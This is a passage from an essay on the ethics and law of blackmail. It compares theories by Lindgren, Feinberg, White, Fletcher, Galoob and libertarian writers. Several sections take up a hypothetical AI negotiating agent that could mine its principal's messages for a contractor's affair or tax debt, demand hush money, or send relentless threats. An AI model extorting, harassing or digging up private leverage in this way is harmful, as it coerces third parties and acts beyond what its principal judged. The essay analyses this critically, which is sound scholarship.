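Lindgren's theory has a similar difficulty with secrets that are nobody else's business. A wife has an obvious interest in knowing about her husband's affair, even if she has no legal right to know, but an employer has no such interest in a worker's sexual orientation. If the worker is entitled to keep it secret, it is hard to see how the employer could own any part of it. Gordon remarks that Lindgren has to invent new rights for third parties, whereas Gordon's own account relies only on the familiar wrong of harming the target.

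Some secrets are of no special interest to anyone. Berman mentions a common example in this literature, a man who wets the bed and would rather his friends and coworkers didn't know. They might laugh at him, but none of them has a claim against him that a blackmailer could settle.

One reply is that leverage is just other people's power to react, and they can have this power without having any right to the information. Levy cites two legal scholars, Richard McAdams and Richard Posner, who think gossip is useful. McAdams sees it as a way to settle disputes about whether someone has broken a social norm, and Posner as a deterrent to minor wrongdoing that takes few resources. If they are right, a person who sells silence about a neighbour's shabby behaviour is taking money in place of a penalty that the community would otherwise impose. But this doesn't help with the man who wets the bed, because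 he has done nothing wrong. And if every reaction counts as someone else's leverage, the theory would make too many acts wrong, since a house seller who mentions a rival buyer is also relying on what a third person might do.

Feinberg's account is more helpful here, because people can owe the target a duty of silence. If it is wrong to expose a man's medical condition, it is wrong to threaten to expose it, even if nobody owns the information. We could therefore use Lindgren's theory for secrets in which other people have a stake, and Feinberg's for secrets in which they have none. This is less elegant than a single theory but gives more plausible answers.

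Neither theory deals well with threats that involve no information. Katz lists threats to cause bad blood at a club, to persuade someone's son to enlist, and to hasten an ailing father's death by leaving the Catholic Church. It is hard to say whose leverage the sender is using in these cases. Berman imagines Nazis who threaten to march through Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them a large sum. The marchers are using their own constitutional rights. Berman finds it forced to say that they are trading on the public's interest in seeing the march, since the public could not make them march.

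The deeper objection is that Lindgren doesn't explain why profiting from other people's leverage is wrong. Berman notes that Lindgren has conceded this. Katz finds it hard to see why such a metaphorical misappropriation should be as serious as robbery. Berman also asks why it isn't equally wrong to waste the wife's bargaining chip by neither telling her nor asking for money. Most people who hear of an affair do just that, and nobody wants to prosecute them.

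Katz nevertheless thinks that Lindgren's theory matches most people's intuitions fairly closely, and that a good theory should explain why blackmailers so often seem to be using someone else's leverage. This seems fair. Lindgren noticed something wrong with many threats, but other threats are wrong for different reasons, such as the threat to march through Skokie, which is cruel no matter who owns the right to march.

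### What an agent can find

An AI negotiator that can read its principal's files and search public records may find much more leverage than the principal would. Some of it will come from the dispute, such as photographs of the defects. The agent may find more by accident, as when it searches old messages for the agreed price and sees a remark about the contractor's unpaid tax. It could also go looking for anything the contractor might pay to hide.

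*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raises a similar question about photographers. One photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a lot of money. Another happens to catch the couple while photographing other people. Someone could describe the second photographer as charging a reasonable fee for suppressing the picture. Does that description also fit a photographer who deliberately hangs around places where such couples meet?

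Gordon's argument is strongest against people who go looking for secrets. She links her central case to what the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt calls a manipulative threat, where disclosure becomes a possibility only because the sender plans to use it to make the target comply. Economists add that uncovering secrets only to conceal them again wastes resources. But Berman thinks that blackmail still seems wrong when the blackmailer learned the secret by chance.

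Lindgren's theory supports Berman on this. What the information is about matters more than how the agent got it. If an agent finds out about the contractor's tax debt by accident, the debt still belongs to the state. An agent also does nothing wrong by deliberately searching for evidence about the defects, which is part of what the homeowner wants it to do.

An accidental discovery is also hard to tell from a search when an agent reads everything. An agent that goes through ten years of messages to understand a dispute isn't looking for an affair, but will probably find one if the messages mention it. So a rule against looking for secrets would leave the agent free to use whatever it came across. A better rule would let the agent mention to the contractor only what bears on the homeowner's claim.

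How the agent found something can also matter because it may create a duty of silence. Perhaps a friend told the homeowner about the affair in confidence, or the agent got into the contractor's private calendar through an account they once shared. On Feinberg's view, the agent would then be threatening to disclose something it had a duty to keep quiet about, at least if the law does or should protect that kind of secret.

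Information in public records usually carries no such duty, but that doesn't make it the homeowner's to trade. If the records show that the contractor had no valid licence when he did her job, that may well bear on her claim. If they show that he never paid a court judgment to an earlier customer, that judgment is the earlier customer's leverage. The agent may still take it into account privately, because it suggests the homeowner could have trouble collecting her money.

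### Selling silence about danger and crime

Suppose the contractor's defective work is wiring that could start a fire, and he has done the same in other houses. The agent offers him a settlement in which he pays $2,400 and the homeowner promises to tell nobody about the wiring. She is entitled to give up her own claim. But by making that promise she also gives up other people's chance to learn that their houses are dangerous, and they get none of the money.

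Lindgren's theory is more convincing here than in the adultery case, because the other customers' interest in the information is so clear. Feinberg would reach the same conclusion if the law could legitimately require people to report a deadly hazard. That seems likely, since such a law would protect people from serious harm and place little burden on those who had to report.

Berman's question about squandered chips applies here too. Many customers never report bad work, so why is it worse to be paid for not reporting it? When the danger is serious, a customer who says nothing may also be doing wrong. But she can still report the work if she hears about a fire in another house, whereas a customer who has sold her silence has promised not to and may worry about having to return the money. The contractor also gains an assurance that he could not get from a customer who merely hasn't complained,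 so he can leave the other houses as they are with less fear of discovery.

The effect could be larger if agents routinely offered silence in thousands of disputes. Contractors would have the most reason to pay for silence from customers with the best evidence, so a regulator might hear mainly from people with weak complaints and people whose contractors refused to pay.

Selling silence about a crime raises the same problem. A victim can settle her own claim for compensation, but the decision to prosecute isn't hers to sell. The public may still need protection from an offender who has paid her in full. Statutes differ on whether she may threaten to report the crime to get what the offender owes her.

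Some promises of confidentiality are unobjectionable. Promising not to reveal the size of a settlement usually does little harm to other customers, and the same is true of dropping a complaint about a badly painted door. In the case of the dangerous wiring, the agent could settle the homeowner's claim and leave her free to report the hazard. It could also insist that the contractor warn his other customers. That demand would use the other customers' leverage for their own benefit, which Lindgren's exception for good faith covers.

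### Messages B, C and D

Message B threatens to report the defective work to the licensing board. Some of that leverage is the homeowner's, because the report would be about her own job and she is one of the customers the board protects. The rest belongs to the contractor's other customers. If the defects are minor, nobody has a duty to report them and the threat is acceptable, though message A, the threat to sue, is better. If the work is dangerous, message B is wrong because it offers to keep quiet about it. Dropping the offer doesn't solve the problem, because a contractor who expects a report whether or not he pays has no reason to pay. The agent should send message A and leave the homeowner to decide separately whether to complain to the board.

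Message C, the threat to report the unpaid tax, is wrong on Lindgren's theory. The claim to the tax belongs to the state, which would demand that the contractor pay what he owes to the tax authority, not $2,400 to a customer. Even though the contractor really owes the homeowner that much, she is using the state's leverage to collect her own debt. Feinberg's answer depends on more facts. If the contractor committed a crime by not paying the tax, the homeowner arguably has a civic duty to report him and may not sell her silence. If he is merely late with a payment, she may have no duty to report him or to keep quiet, and Feinberg would not make the threat a crime. Lindgren's answer is more convincing, since the homeowner is no more entitled to settle a small tax debt than a large one.

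The two accounts disagree most clearly about message D, the demand for $10,000 to keep the affair from the contractor's wife. Lindgren would call it blackmail, because the homeowner has no part in the marriage and the money would go to her instead of the wife. Feinberg would consider the homeowner's gain unjust but would not punish the threat, unless she or her agent had a duty to keep the affair secret. This disagreement doesn't matter much for an agent deciding what to send, because even if message D should be legal, the agent would be charging the contractor for something that concerns his wife and has nothing to do with the homeowner's claim.

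## What the threat does to the target

Lindgren and Feinberg focus mainly on the homeowner, asking whose leverage she is using and what duties she has to speak or keep quiet. Ordinary people seem to start with what happens to the contractor when he opens message D, the demand for $10,000 to keep his affair from his wife. Robinson (2013), in *Testing Competing Theories*, reports that they see the core of blackmail as harm to the person who receives the threat.

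That harm is harder to identify than it looks. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, begins with a successful threat. Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he will be sorry, and Brown stays away. Beating Brown up would be wrong, but Green hasn't done it and now won't, so the question is what she has done to him so far.

One answer is that Brown's choice wasn't free. White thinks this explains very little unless we can define a free choice without mentioning coercion. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to do so. On his account, a threat coerces people if they cannot resist the desire to avoid the consequence and would prefer not to act on that desire. White tests this account with the example of a supervisor who wants an employee's reports by the end of the day. She may threaten to fire him if they are late, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres. Yet he would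 probably find the threat to fire him harder to resist, because losing a job is worse than losing a set of tyres. If the pressure on his will were what mattered, the threat to fire him would be more objectionable.

Another answer, from the philosopher A. J. Julius, is that coercers give people reasons to act that they would not otherwise have. But a coach who makes latecomers run extra laps also gives players a new reason to arrive on time, without wronging them.

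### White's two principles

White concludes that it matters whether the threatened act is itself wrong, and offers two principles for how it matters. Suppose A threatens to do x unless B does y, in order to get B to do y. Under Strong Deontic Dependence ("deontic" refers to what is permissible or forbidden), other things being equal, the threat wrongs B if, and only if, carrying it out after a refusal would be independently wrong. "Independently" excludes acts that are wrong only because they carry out a wrongful threat. Strong Deontic Dependence is close to the threat principle, but it concerns whether the threat wrongs the target in particular. Weak Deontic Dependence drops the "only if", so a threat to do something wrong is still presumptively wrong, but other threats can be wrong too.

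White rejects the strong principle because of blackmail and another example that involves no secret. In that example, an author tries to get a date by threatening to burn the only copy of a book manuscript, knowing that the other person won't want to see the author's career ruined. Burning the manuscript would be foolish but permissible, while threatening to burn it to get a date is still wrong.

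The weak principle is harder to give up. A private investigator may refuse to look into a jewel theft unless the owner pays $1,000, but a police detective may not, and the only apparent difference is that the detective has a duty to investigate. White considers one possible counterexample, in which someone tries to stop a friend from having an affair by threatening to have one too. White thinks that if this threat is permissible, it is because its good purpose outweighs the presumption against it. That would explain why the threat seems like a last resort.

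White rejects the suggestion that threatening to do wrong is wrong because people who make such threats are ready to carry them out, and such readiness is itself wrong. White argues that this cannot explain why bluffs are wrong. If Gray threatens to break Black's finger unless he tells her something, his complaint seems the same whether or not she means it. The suggestion also identifies the wrong victim in some cases. If Gray tells Black she will hurt a third person, Blue, unless he complies, her readiness may wrong Blue, but she has also wronged Black by using the threat to control him.

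### A responsibility that belongs to someone else

White's own explanation begins with what he calls deliberative security, which people have about an option if they can reasonably assume that choosing it won't affect whether others behave permissibly. Brown has lost this security about going to Malibu. But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because a friend who warns you that Ralph punches people who mention his nose causes the same loss without wronging you.

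White argues that the friend is different because the friend hasn't refused to do anything that was the friend's job. Adults are responsible for making sure they act permissibly. A mugger who demands a wallet at gunpoint announces that they won't do this, so the victim now has to make sure the mugger doesn't shoot. White finds this easier to see if the mugger threatens a bystander instead. The person with the wallet then cannot responsibly decide what to do with the money without considering the bystander's life, and might deserve criticism for callously refusing to pay.

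Responsibility moves to the victim only in a practical sense, since the mugger is still fully responsible for any shooting. White compares this to theft, in which the thief gains control of the property but no right to it. Likewise, the victim has no duty to manage the mugger's conduct but has to do so in practice.

This account also applies to some threats of permissible acts. The author with the manuscript is responsible for not wrecking their own career. That responsibility is a matter of prudence, but it is still the author's, and it shouldn't fall to someone deciding whether to go on a date.

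For blackmail, White draws a further distinction between two kinds of responsibility. In his example, Red knows about Gold's affair, and it would be permissible for him to tell her spouse. Whether telling is permissible depends on the balance of moral reasons, since it would cause both spouses pain and might end the marriage. Red therefore has what White calls an executive responsibility to do only what is permissible, and a judgmental responsibility to weigh the reasons for and against telling. He could meet the first by luck while neglecting the second, for example by telling the spouse on a whim when there happened to be good reason to do so.

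When Red demands money, he gives up the second responsibility. Whether the spouse finds out now depends on whether Gold thinks avoiding the harm is worth the price, rather than on whether Red judges the harm to be justified. Gold has to settle a question that Red should settle, and the price has no bearing on the right answer.

White contrasts this with a threat to tell the spouse unless Gold confesses herself. It uses the same secret and may be just as frightening, but it doesn't seem objectionable in the same way. Her refusal to confess could be a good reason for Red to speak, so he may still be using his judgment. (If Gold's marriage is none of Red's business, White adds, it would probably be wrong for him to go straight to her spouse too.)

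Berman treats a demand that fits the threatened act as evidence of a decent motive, while White asks whether meeting the demand would change the case for carrying out the threat. On White's view, the homeowner may send message A, the threat to sue, because her unpaid claim justifies a lawsuit and payment would remove that justification. If the contractor owes her the money, it is reasonable to make him consider that he may end up in court if he keeps it.

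The test is less clear for threats outside personal life. Suppose a factory owner threatens to close a plant unless the workers accept lower wages. Closing it would badly hurt the town, so the owner should weigh that harm. If the plant is losing money, lower wages bear directly on whether to close it. If it makes a good profit and the owner simply wants more, White's reasoning seems to count against the threat, although many people would call it hard bargaining. The answer depends on whether closing a profitable plant needs a moral justification, which White's theory doesn't settle.

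An example that Berman's chapter uses against Michael Gorr can also be used to challenge White more directly. An acquaintance who knows of a husband's affair has investigated and thought hard, and still can't tell whether the wife ought to know. It seems acceptable to flip a coin, or to let an uninvolved person choose. Why not let the husband's willingness to pay decide? Berman's rationale is that the acquaintance can't hold an auction, because inviting the wife to bid would reveal the secret. So the acquaintance estimates what the information is worth to the wife and offers it to the husband for slightly more.

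White could answer that this acquaintance has already weighed the reasons on each side and found them balanced, whereas an ordinary blackmailer never weighs them. The answer is fair, but it brings White close to the 2011 version of Berman's theory, which also condemns people for threatening a harm they haven't properly considered. White still has the advantage of explaining why the husband has a complaint. Unlike a coin flip, a demand for money makes him responsible for the outcome and charges him for it.

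### Consent and fear

Unlike the threat principle, Lamond's *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* presumes that threats are impermissible, because of their effect on the validity of the target's consent. He thinks they are often justified once we consider everything. The employee who says she will leave unless she gets a raise therefore needs a justification, which her freedom to change jobs presumably supplies. We should then ask what justifies the acceptable threats rather than what is wrong with blackmail.

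That order is sensible for anyone deciding whether to send a threat, but it may be backwards as an explanation of why a threat is wrong. White mentions a car buyer who threatens to go elsewhere unless the dealer includes an extended warranty. Nobody thinks this threat makes the dealer's agreement invalid. If only wrongful threats invalidate consent, we need to know which threats are wrongful before we can say whose consent is invalid. White suspects that coerced consent is invalid because coercion is an impermissible way of getting it. If so, the invalidity of the consent can't be what makes coercion wrong.

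The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil tries to avoid this circularity by arguing that people cannot validly consent if a threat has taken away an option they were entitled to, such as keeping both their money and their lives. White replies with the example of a property appraiser who promises to come on a certain day, then cancels and says she will have to come a day earlier. The owner was entitled to the original appointment, but if he lets her in on the earlier day, his permission is still valid.

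The case of Oscar Wilde and his blackmailer, Allen, raises another doubt. Wilde gave Allen a half-sovereign after hearing his proposal. The legal scholar Stephen Galoob observes in *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* that if Wilde had then slipped the coin out of Allen's purse, it would have been theft. So a target's payment can apparently be valid even though the proposal that led to it was wrong.

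Levy bases the case for criminalizing blackmail on fear instead of consent. Menacing, harassment and stalking are crimes because they are likely to cause the victim especially great fear and anxiety, and usually because the offender intends that. Levy thinks blackmail should be a crime for the same reason. One objection is that disclosure can cause just as much distress and remains legal. Levy answers that society also values protection from emotional injury, though less than free speech, and can provide it when someone is only selling silence.

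The answer deals with disclosure, but many lawful threats are terrifying too. An employee with a mortgage may be more frightened by a threat to fire him than a husband is by a threat to expose a brief affair. Levy could extend the reply by saying that employers need to be able to dismiss people and creditors need to be able to sue, and that these interests outweigh the fear. That seems right, but it separates wrongful threats from acceptable ones by judging which frightening threats serve a purpose worth protecting, rather than by the fear itself. Fear is a better explanation of why blackmail is serious enough to be a crime.

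### Demands that can come back

A blackmailer who takes a husband's money to keep quiet about an affair still knows the secret and can demand more. The legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory on this fact in *Blackmail: The Paradigmatic Crime* (1993). As Berman summarizes it, Fletcher thinks the main concern of criminal law is to prevent and undo relationships in which one person dominates another. The blackmailer can reveal the affair to the wife only once, but "the prospect of repeated demands" tends to keep the target in a subordinate position. Fletcher therefore regards blackmail as a model for understanding other crimes, while most writers treat it as an anomaly.

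The fear of further demands is realistic. Kingsley Napley's *Insights from a media litigator* (2023), a law firm's advice to people facing blackmail, warns that paying usually doesn't solve the problem because the blackmailer will probably want more. Being rational doesn't protect the target. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* points out that the better people are at ignoring money they have already spent, the more exposed they are to repeated demands. A husband who has paid $10,000 can't get it back by refusing the next demand, and his secret could still do as much damage as before.

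Berman objects with the example of a judicial nominee who once smoked marijuana. He isn't ashamed of it, but it could prevent his confirmation. On the eve of the vote, someone demands $10,000 to keep it from the Senate committee. After the vote he will hardly care who knows, so he can pay once without fearing a second demand. Fletcher's theory implies that this demand should not be a crime, which few people would accept.

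Another problem with treating domination as the wrong in blackmail is that accepted relationships also involve power over others. Parents have power over children, teachers have it over students, and the criminal law gives it to prison guards over inmates. Stephen Latham, an early critic, concluded that the blackmailer must be doing something wrong apart from creating a relationship of domination. Fletcher agreed and thought the wrong was obvious, since blackmail is coercive and exploitative and trades unfairly on what belongs to others. Berman replies that these claims are the ones in dispute.

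Fletcher's theory explains why threatening a disclosure can be worse than making it. The theory works better when combined with White's account, which explains which continuing relationships are objectionable. A husband who pays a blackmailer every few months has to keep making a decision that should never have been his. A customer who gets a threat to sue with each overdue invoice may feel just as harried, but each threat concerns a new debt, and the customer can stop the threats by paying on time.

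### What the target buys

Most theories of blackmail concentrate on the proposal. Galoob's *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* argues that we must also look at the agreement made if the target accepts. On this account, blackmail proposals are coercive and blackmail agreements are fraudulent.

For the first part, Galoob draws on Shaw's theory of disregard, in which the blackmailer also tries to take over a decision that belongs to the target. In Wilde's case, the decision was what to do with his own money. The second part concerns what people normally get from an agreement, which is a commitment from the other side and a way to enforce it, such as a lawsuit. Even someone who signs a grossly unfair contract can sue if the other party doesn't perform. The target of blackmail has no comparable remedy, and suing over a broken promise of silence would risk publicizing the secret.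 The blackmailer therefore takes money for a promise that lacks the usual value of a promise. Galoob finds the fraud in this promise of silence, whereas Dominiak and Wysocki find it in the blackmailer's lie about intending to carry out the threat.

This lets Galoob answer people who say that a target who accepts the deal has ratified it, as someone who signs a contract under pressure can sometimes do later. Galoob's answer is that a worthless agreement cannot ratify the coercion that produced it. The argument also gives libertarians a reason to oppose blackmail, since they already accept that fraud should be illegal.

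A New Zealand appeal with a hearing date in August 2026 shows why it matters whether a threatened person later ratifies a contract. One man had made payments to another after threats of prosecution. According to the Courts of New Zealand's *Appellants submissions* (2026), the High Court held that such threats are duress and make an agreement voidable, meaning the threatened person can cancel it. The appellant stressed that the payer had waited several years and had behaved as though he wanted to keep the contract. The Courts of New Zealand's *Respondents submissions* (2026) argued that the money bought an ongoing promise not to report him, which made the contract illegal and of no effect. On this argument, there was nothing for him to ratify.

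Fletcher's theory supports the respondents' approach. People who keep paying because they are still afraid can look content with the bargain. A rule that treats years of payment as acceptance could reward the blackmailers who keep their targets frightened longest.

Galoob's main difficulty is that fraud normally involves deception. A husband who pays a blackmailer may know that he can't enforce the promise of silence, and may pay because a poor chance of silence is better than none. Galoob notes that criminal fraud, unlike the civil wrong, doesn't always require the victim to have relied on the deception. That helps with the legal definition, but an offer that both sides know is worthless is an odd sort of fraud. Some blackmailers also keep their word. The judicial nominee needs silence for one night, and if he gets it, he has received everything he paid for. The demand was still wrong, so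 the coercive proposal must account for most of what is wrong with blackmail.

### When an AI agent promises silence

Suppose the contractor pays the $10,000 demanded in message D, and the homeowner's agent promises that the contractor's wife will never hear of the affair. If the agent learned of the affair from the homeowner's old messages, those messages still exist. If the system logs what the agent reads, the secret is also in that log and any backups. The agent could delete its own notes and truthfully report doing so without knowing about the other copies.

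The promise could then fail even though everyone meant to keep it. Suppose the homeowner uses another agent a year later in a new dispute with the contractor. It reads the same messages and finds the affair, but it doesn't know that he has already paid, so it could make the same threat again. A human blackmailer who asks twice at least knows about the first payment. A well-designed system could keep a record of past settlements and make later agents check it, but the contractor can't know whether this one does. Galoob's point about worthless promises is therefore stronger here.

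Message A doesn't have this problem. If the contractor pays the $2,400, the homeowner can sign a release, which is a promise not to sue him over the work. He then doesn't need to care what remains in her files. If another agent demands the money again, he can show it the release. He can also show the release to a judge without revealing anything he wants to hide. An agent that sends message A should offer a release with it.

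Persistence is a risk with both messages. A person has to write each new demand, and may lose their nerve or start to feel sorry for the target. An agent could send a new message every morning for a year without further effort from its principal. With message D, this would make the subordination that Fletcher describes much easier to maintain. With message A, it could turn an acceptable threat into something like the harassment that Levy compares blackmail to. The homeowner's claim justifies telling the contractor that she will sue if he doesn't pay by a certain date, but not sending him forty reminders in a week, since he already knows what she intends and the extra messages can only wear him down.

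The contractor may also not know whether the homeowner wrote message D herself or has never seen it, so he can't tell whether anyone will read a plea for mercy. If the agent will write to his wife automatically when the deadline passes, nobody will consider whether she ought to know, and White's complaint applies in full. If the homeowner would stop and think before letting that happen, she has kept some of her responsibility. But the contractor can't tell which will happen, so he has to act as if the decision were his alone.

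White's account is harder to apply if the homeowner knows nothing about the message, because it depends on somebody disowning a responsibility. She hasn't disowned hers, and an AI agent may not have any to disown. White does say that responsible people look out for moral risks in what they undertake, as a judge watches for possible sources of bias. By that standard, the homeowner was careless if she ignored the risks of using an agent, but carelessness is a lesser charge than coercion. Levy's and Fletcher's accounts fit this case more easily, because the contractor's fear and subordination don't depend on what the sender was thinking.

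The agent can easily remove the uncertainty in message A by naming the homeowner, confirming that she has approved the threat to sue, and telling the contractor how to reach her. The same openness would not make message D acceptable. Even if the homeowner proved that every copy was gone and never asked for money again, the contractor would still have had to pay her $10,000 to settle whether his wife should know about the affair, and his money has no bearing on that question.

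## The cost of threatening and the case for legal blackmail

A contractor who pays a homeowner $10,000 not to tell his wife about his affair would rather have the silence than the money, and the homeowner would rather have the money. Economists usually favour voluntary exchanges because both sides expect to gain. Berman therefore sees a second puzzle about blackmail, namely why the law forbids this sale when it permits most others.

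Most economists who have written on blackmail would keep it illegal because they think it wastes resources, while libertarians would legalize it. The economists' argument depends on the resources needed to make a threat, and AI is changing that.

### Digging up secrets to bury them again

The best-known economic argument against legal blackmail comes from Ginsburg and Shechtman (1993), *Blackmail: An Economic Analysis of the Law*, which had circulated unpublished since 1979. In their example, a blackmailer can spend $200 on research to uncover a secret that someone will pay $300 to suppress. If blackmail is legal, the research is profitable. The $300 only moves from one person to another, but the $200 of research produces nothing, because the secret ends up as well hidden as before. Ginsburg and Shechtman argue that no rational planner would tolerate an industry "dedicated to digging up dirt,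 at real resource cost, and then reburying it". The economist Ronald Coase later endorsed the argument.

Now suppose a newspaper would pay $200 for the same story. An investigator who can research it for $180 would do so anyway, so letting the investigator sell silence to the subject for up to $200 encourages no extra digging. A higher price would reward investigators for digging up secrets that no newspaper wants. Ginsburg and Shechtman would therefore cap the price at what the newspaper would pay.

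They extend the reasoning to a landowner's fence. Up to a certain height, the fence gives the owner more privacy. Beyond that, extra height only costs money and blocks the neighbour's view. A threat to build to the useful height is ordinary bargaining, but a threat to build higher leads to extra haggling, and the owner may put up boards to prove he is serious and then take them down. They would let people threaten a lawful act that would bring them some material benefit, but not one that would only satisfy their spite or give them a reputation for carrying out threats. Satisfying spite may have value to the spiteful, but courts can't easily find out who really feels it.

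This rule permits message A, because suing could get the homeowner her $2,400. It forbids message D, because she would gain nothing material by telling the contractor's wife. The rule gives much the same results as asking whether the sender would still have a reason to act after a refusal, but a court would need to know less about the sender's mind to apply it.

Blackmail might also do some good, if the fear of it deterred bad behaviour. In 1975 the economist William Landes and Richard Posner answered that when society leaves some conduct unpunished, it has judged that catching people isn't worth the expense. Blackmailers would incur that expense anyway. Posner later examined seven kinds of secret and found none for which legal blackmail would clearly be beneficial. But Berman points out that Posner thought the arguments inconclusive for undetected crimes and for lawful but disreputable acts.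 Posner favoured keeping the ban in those cases because changing the law takes political effort. That is a reason not to campaign for repeal, but it doesn't explain why blackmail should be a crime.

Ginsburg and Shechtman doubt that the deterrence is always useful. In an example they borrow, a bookmaker threatens to tell a gambler's elderly, pious parents about his betting. The parents don't know about the gambling, so only the report would hurt them. If fear of the bookmaker makes the son stop, he loses a pleasure and they may gain nothing. The example is less convincing if he is gambling away money they will need.

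### Secrets learned by chance

James Lindgren objected that a blackmailer may have spent nothing to learn the secret. An acquaintance who happens to see a husband with another woman, for example, hasn't wasted any effort on research. Berman thinks the economists never answered this objection successfully.

Coase replied that the blackmail transaction uses up resources. But every bargain does, as Lindgren pointed out, and people still bargain when they expect to gain more than they use up. Ginsburg and Shechtman replied that someone who carries out a threat after a refusal gains only credibility for the next threat. By asking for money, the lucky acquaintance has gone into the blackmail business, and any expense of exposing the husband is an investment in future blackmail.

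Berman makes three points against this. Carrying out the threat usually takes almost no effort, as the economist Steven Shavell observed, because the blackmailer may only have to post a photograph. The blackmailer may also act from spite, which Ginsburg and Shechtman admit is a preference like any other. Finally, a reputation for carrying out threats is valuable in legitimate business too, so someone who carries out a threat to build that reputation is not necessarily investing in blackmail.

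Shavell offered a different reason to ban blackmail over secrets learned by chance. If such blackmail were legal, people would take excessive precautions or give up harmless activities that might embarrass them. Berman doubts that the effect would be large, and notes that the argument applies only to innocent conduct. If the fear of blackmail led husbands to have fewer affairs, for example, society might welcome it.

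Shavell's argument is still useful because it includes the precautions that potential targets take, even if they never receive a threat. The waste that Ginsburg and Shechtman describe mostly disappears when secrets are easy to find, but potential targets could take more precautions. A contractor who knows that any customer's AI agent can search years of messages may stop writing candidly to customers.

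### Blackmail, Inc.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein rejected inefficiency as a sufficient reason to make something a crime. In *Blackmail, Inc.* (1983), he argued that the criminal law should be concerned with force and fraud. Blackmail normally involves neither, but Epstein thought it would lead to fraud if it were legal. He imagined a company that advertises for embarrassing information and sells silence to the people it concerns. Some of them would steal or cheat to pay. The company would also benefit from keeping its customers' secrets from everyone else, so it would teach them to hide the truth better.

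Berman objects that many secrets don't involve fraud. A man who wets the bed defrauds nobody by not telling his coworkers, so a company that helped him hide it would not be assisting a fraud. As for theft, young men have stolen to buy engagement rings, but that is not a reason to ban jewellers. Epstein needs to explain how closely a business must be connected to other people's crimes before it becomes criminal itself. Epstein also has no objection to a blackmailer who demands sex instead of money, at least if the target has no duty to reveal the secret.

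Even if blackmail is wasteful, making it a crime may not be the best way to reduce it. Another legal scholar, Joseph Isenbergh, would rely mainly on making promises of silence unenforceable. If a husband can't sue a blackmailer who takes his money and talks, he won't pay much, and few people will bother to blackmail him. A criminal ban can have the opposite effect by making the promise of silence more believable and therefore worth more to the husband. Once the secret is out, he has no reason to hide the blackmail, so a blackmailer who takes the money and talks risks prison.

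Isenbergh wanted to permit the sale of secrets that people had learned without effort, but courts can't easily tell how someone learned a secret. So he proposed that courts enforce a promise of silence if the parties already knew each other, unless the secret concerned a crime or a civil wrong such as negligence. The homeowner and the contractor knew each other, so this rule would seem to let her sell her silence about his affair, but not about a tax crime.

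AI agents make both of Isenbergh's ideas less reliable. The fact that a blackmailer knows the victim is no longer much evidence that they learned the secret by chance, because an agent can search everything its principal has ever received from acquaintances. And a low price for silence discourages blackmail only if the attempt takes some effort, which an agent can greatly reduce.

### The libertarian case

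Murray Rothbard argued in 1962 that blackmail would be legal in a free society. In passages that Dominiak and Wysocki quote, he reasons that people own themselves and their knowledge, so they may share what they know or keep it to themselves. If they may do either for free, they may also take money for it. On this view, the blackmailer sells silence without using or threatening violence.

Block (2001), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Blackmail*, develops the argument in detail. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes the victim give up one thing he owns to keep another. A blackmailer's target owns his money but not his reputation, because a reputation consists of other people's thoughts, which nobody can own. So the blackmailer doesn't threaten to take anything that belongs to the target.

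Blackmail lets a husband buy silence, an option he wouldn't have if a gossip simply told his wife his secret. The law generally lets the husband propose such a payment himself, and libertarians ask why the same exchange should be a crime when the other party proposes it.

Block disputes the claim that money can corrupt an otherwise innocent act. He thinks that in the usual examples, either the payment breaks an agreement or there is no good reason to ban it. A police officer who charges a citizen for stopping a mugger breaks an agreement with whoever pays the police. A disc jockey who secretly takes money from record companies to play their records breaks an agreement with the radio station. If the station announced publicly that its disc jockeys chose records this way, Block would see nothing illegal in it. He thinks prostitution should be legal.

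Block's position is consistent, and he accepts results that most people would reject. He would let people threaten to report a crime they know the target didn't commit, since he thinks false accusations should be legal. He would also let an employer threaten to fire a worker who refuses to sleep with her.

Berman replies that most criminal law theorists don't accept that the state may punish only violations of persons and property. Block compares a blackmailer to a baker who exchanges bread for money. But the baker would be justified in keeping the bread, while someone who threatens to out a gay man would not be justified in outing him. People could have a right not to lose their property through threats to wrong them, even if the wrong isn't violent. Berman admits that this won't persuade a committed libertarian.

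### The reply from fraud

Dominiak and Wysocki try to answer Rothbard and Block on libertarian terms. They first attack the theory of coercion behind the argument, which holds that a proposal is coercive if and only if it threatens to violate someone's rights. In one counterexample, a traveller warns a gunman that he is armed too and will shoot to protect his wallet. The warning seems acceptable even if shooting someone over a wallet would be wrong. In another, a cleaner who agreed to wash some clothes for $10 refuses to return them for less than $15. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer denies that the customer is coerced, since he could sue for his clothes.

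These examples weaken Block's argument less than they seem to. They suggest that a threat to violate rights can be permissible, or can fail to coerce. But the case for legal blackmail depends on the converse claim, that a threat is coercive only if carrying it out would violate rights. Wertheimer accepts that claim. White's example of a writer who threatens to burn his own manuscript to get a date is a better counterexample, though a libertarian could answer that the threat is nasty but not a crime.

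The argument from fraud is more promising. Libertarians agree that a seller may not take money for a radio and deliver a box of scrap metal, and that a borrower may not take a loan he doesn't intend to repay. They also think that lying and making exchanges are each legal, so they already accept that two lawful acts can be unlawful together. A blackmailer who would never have told the wife gets the husband's money by lying about what he would do. Dominiak and Wysocki conclude that this is fraud, and that it is also fraud if the blackmailer hasn't decided what he would do.

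The legal scholar Scott Altman thinks many blackmailers would not disclose what they know if they couldn't bargain, because disclosure takes some effort, may be unwelcome, and can give the speaker a reputation as a gossip. If blackmailers are bluffing in this way, a ban saves their targets money, but if they mean what they say, it deprives targets of the chance to buy silence. Dominiak and Wysocki would therefore ban only fraudulent blackmail, where the threat is a bluff.

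That leaves sincere blackmailers free, including someone who would tell the wife out of pure malice. Dominiak and Wysocki accept this, since they want only to show that libertarians have a reason to ban some blackmail. They think a bluffer would find it hard to avoid the charge by deciding to carry out the threat, because people can't easily form an intention to do something they have no reason to do.

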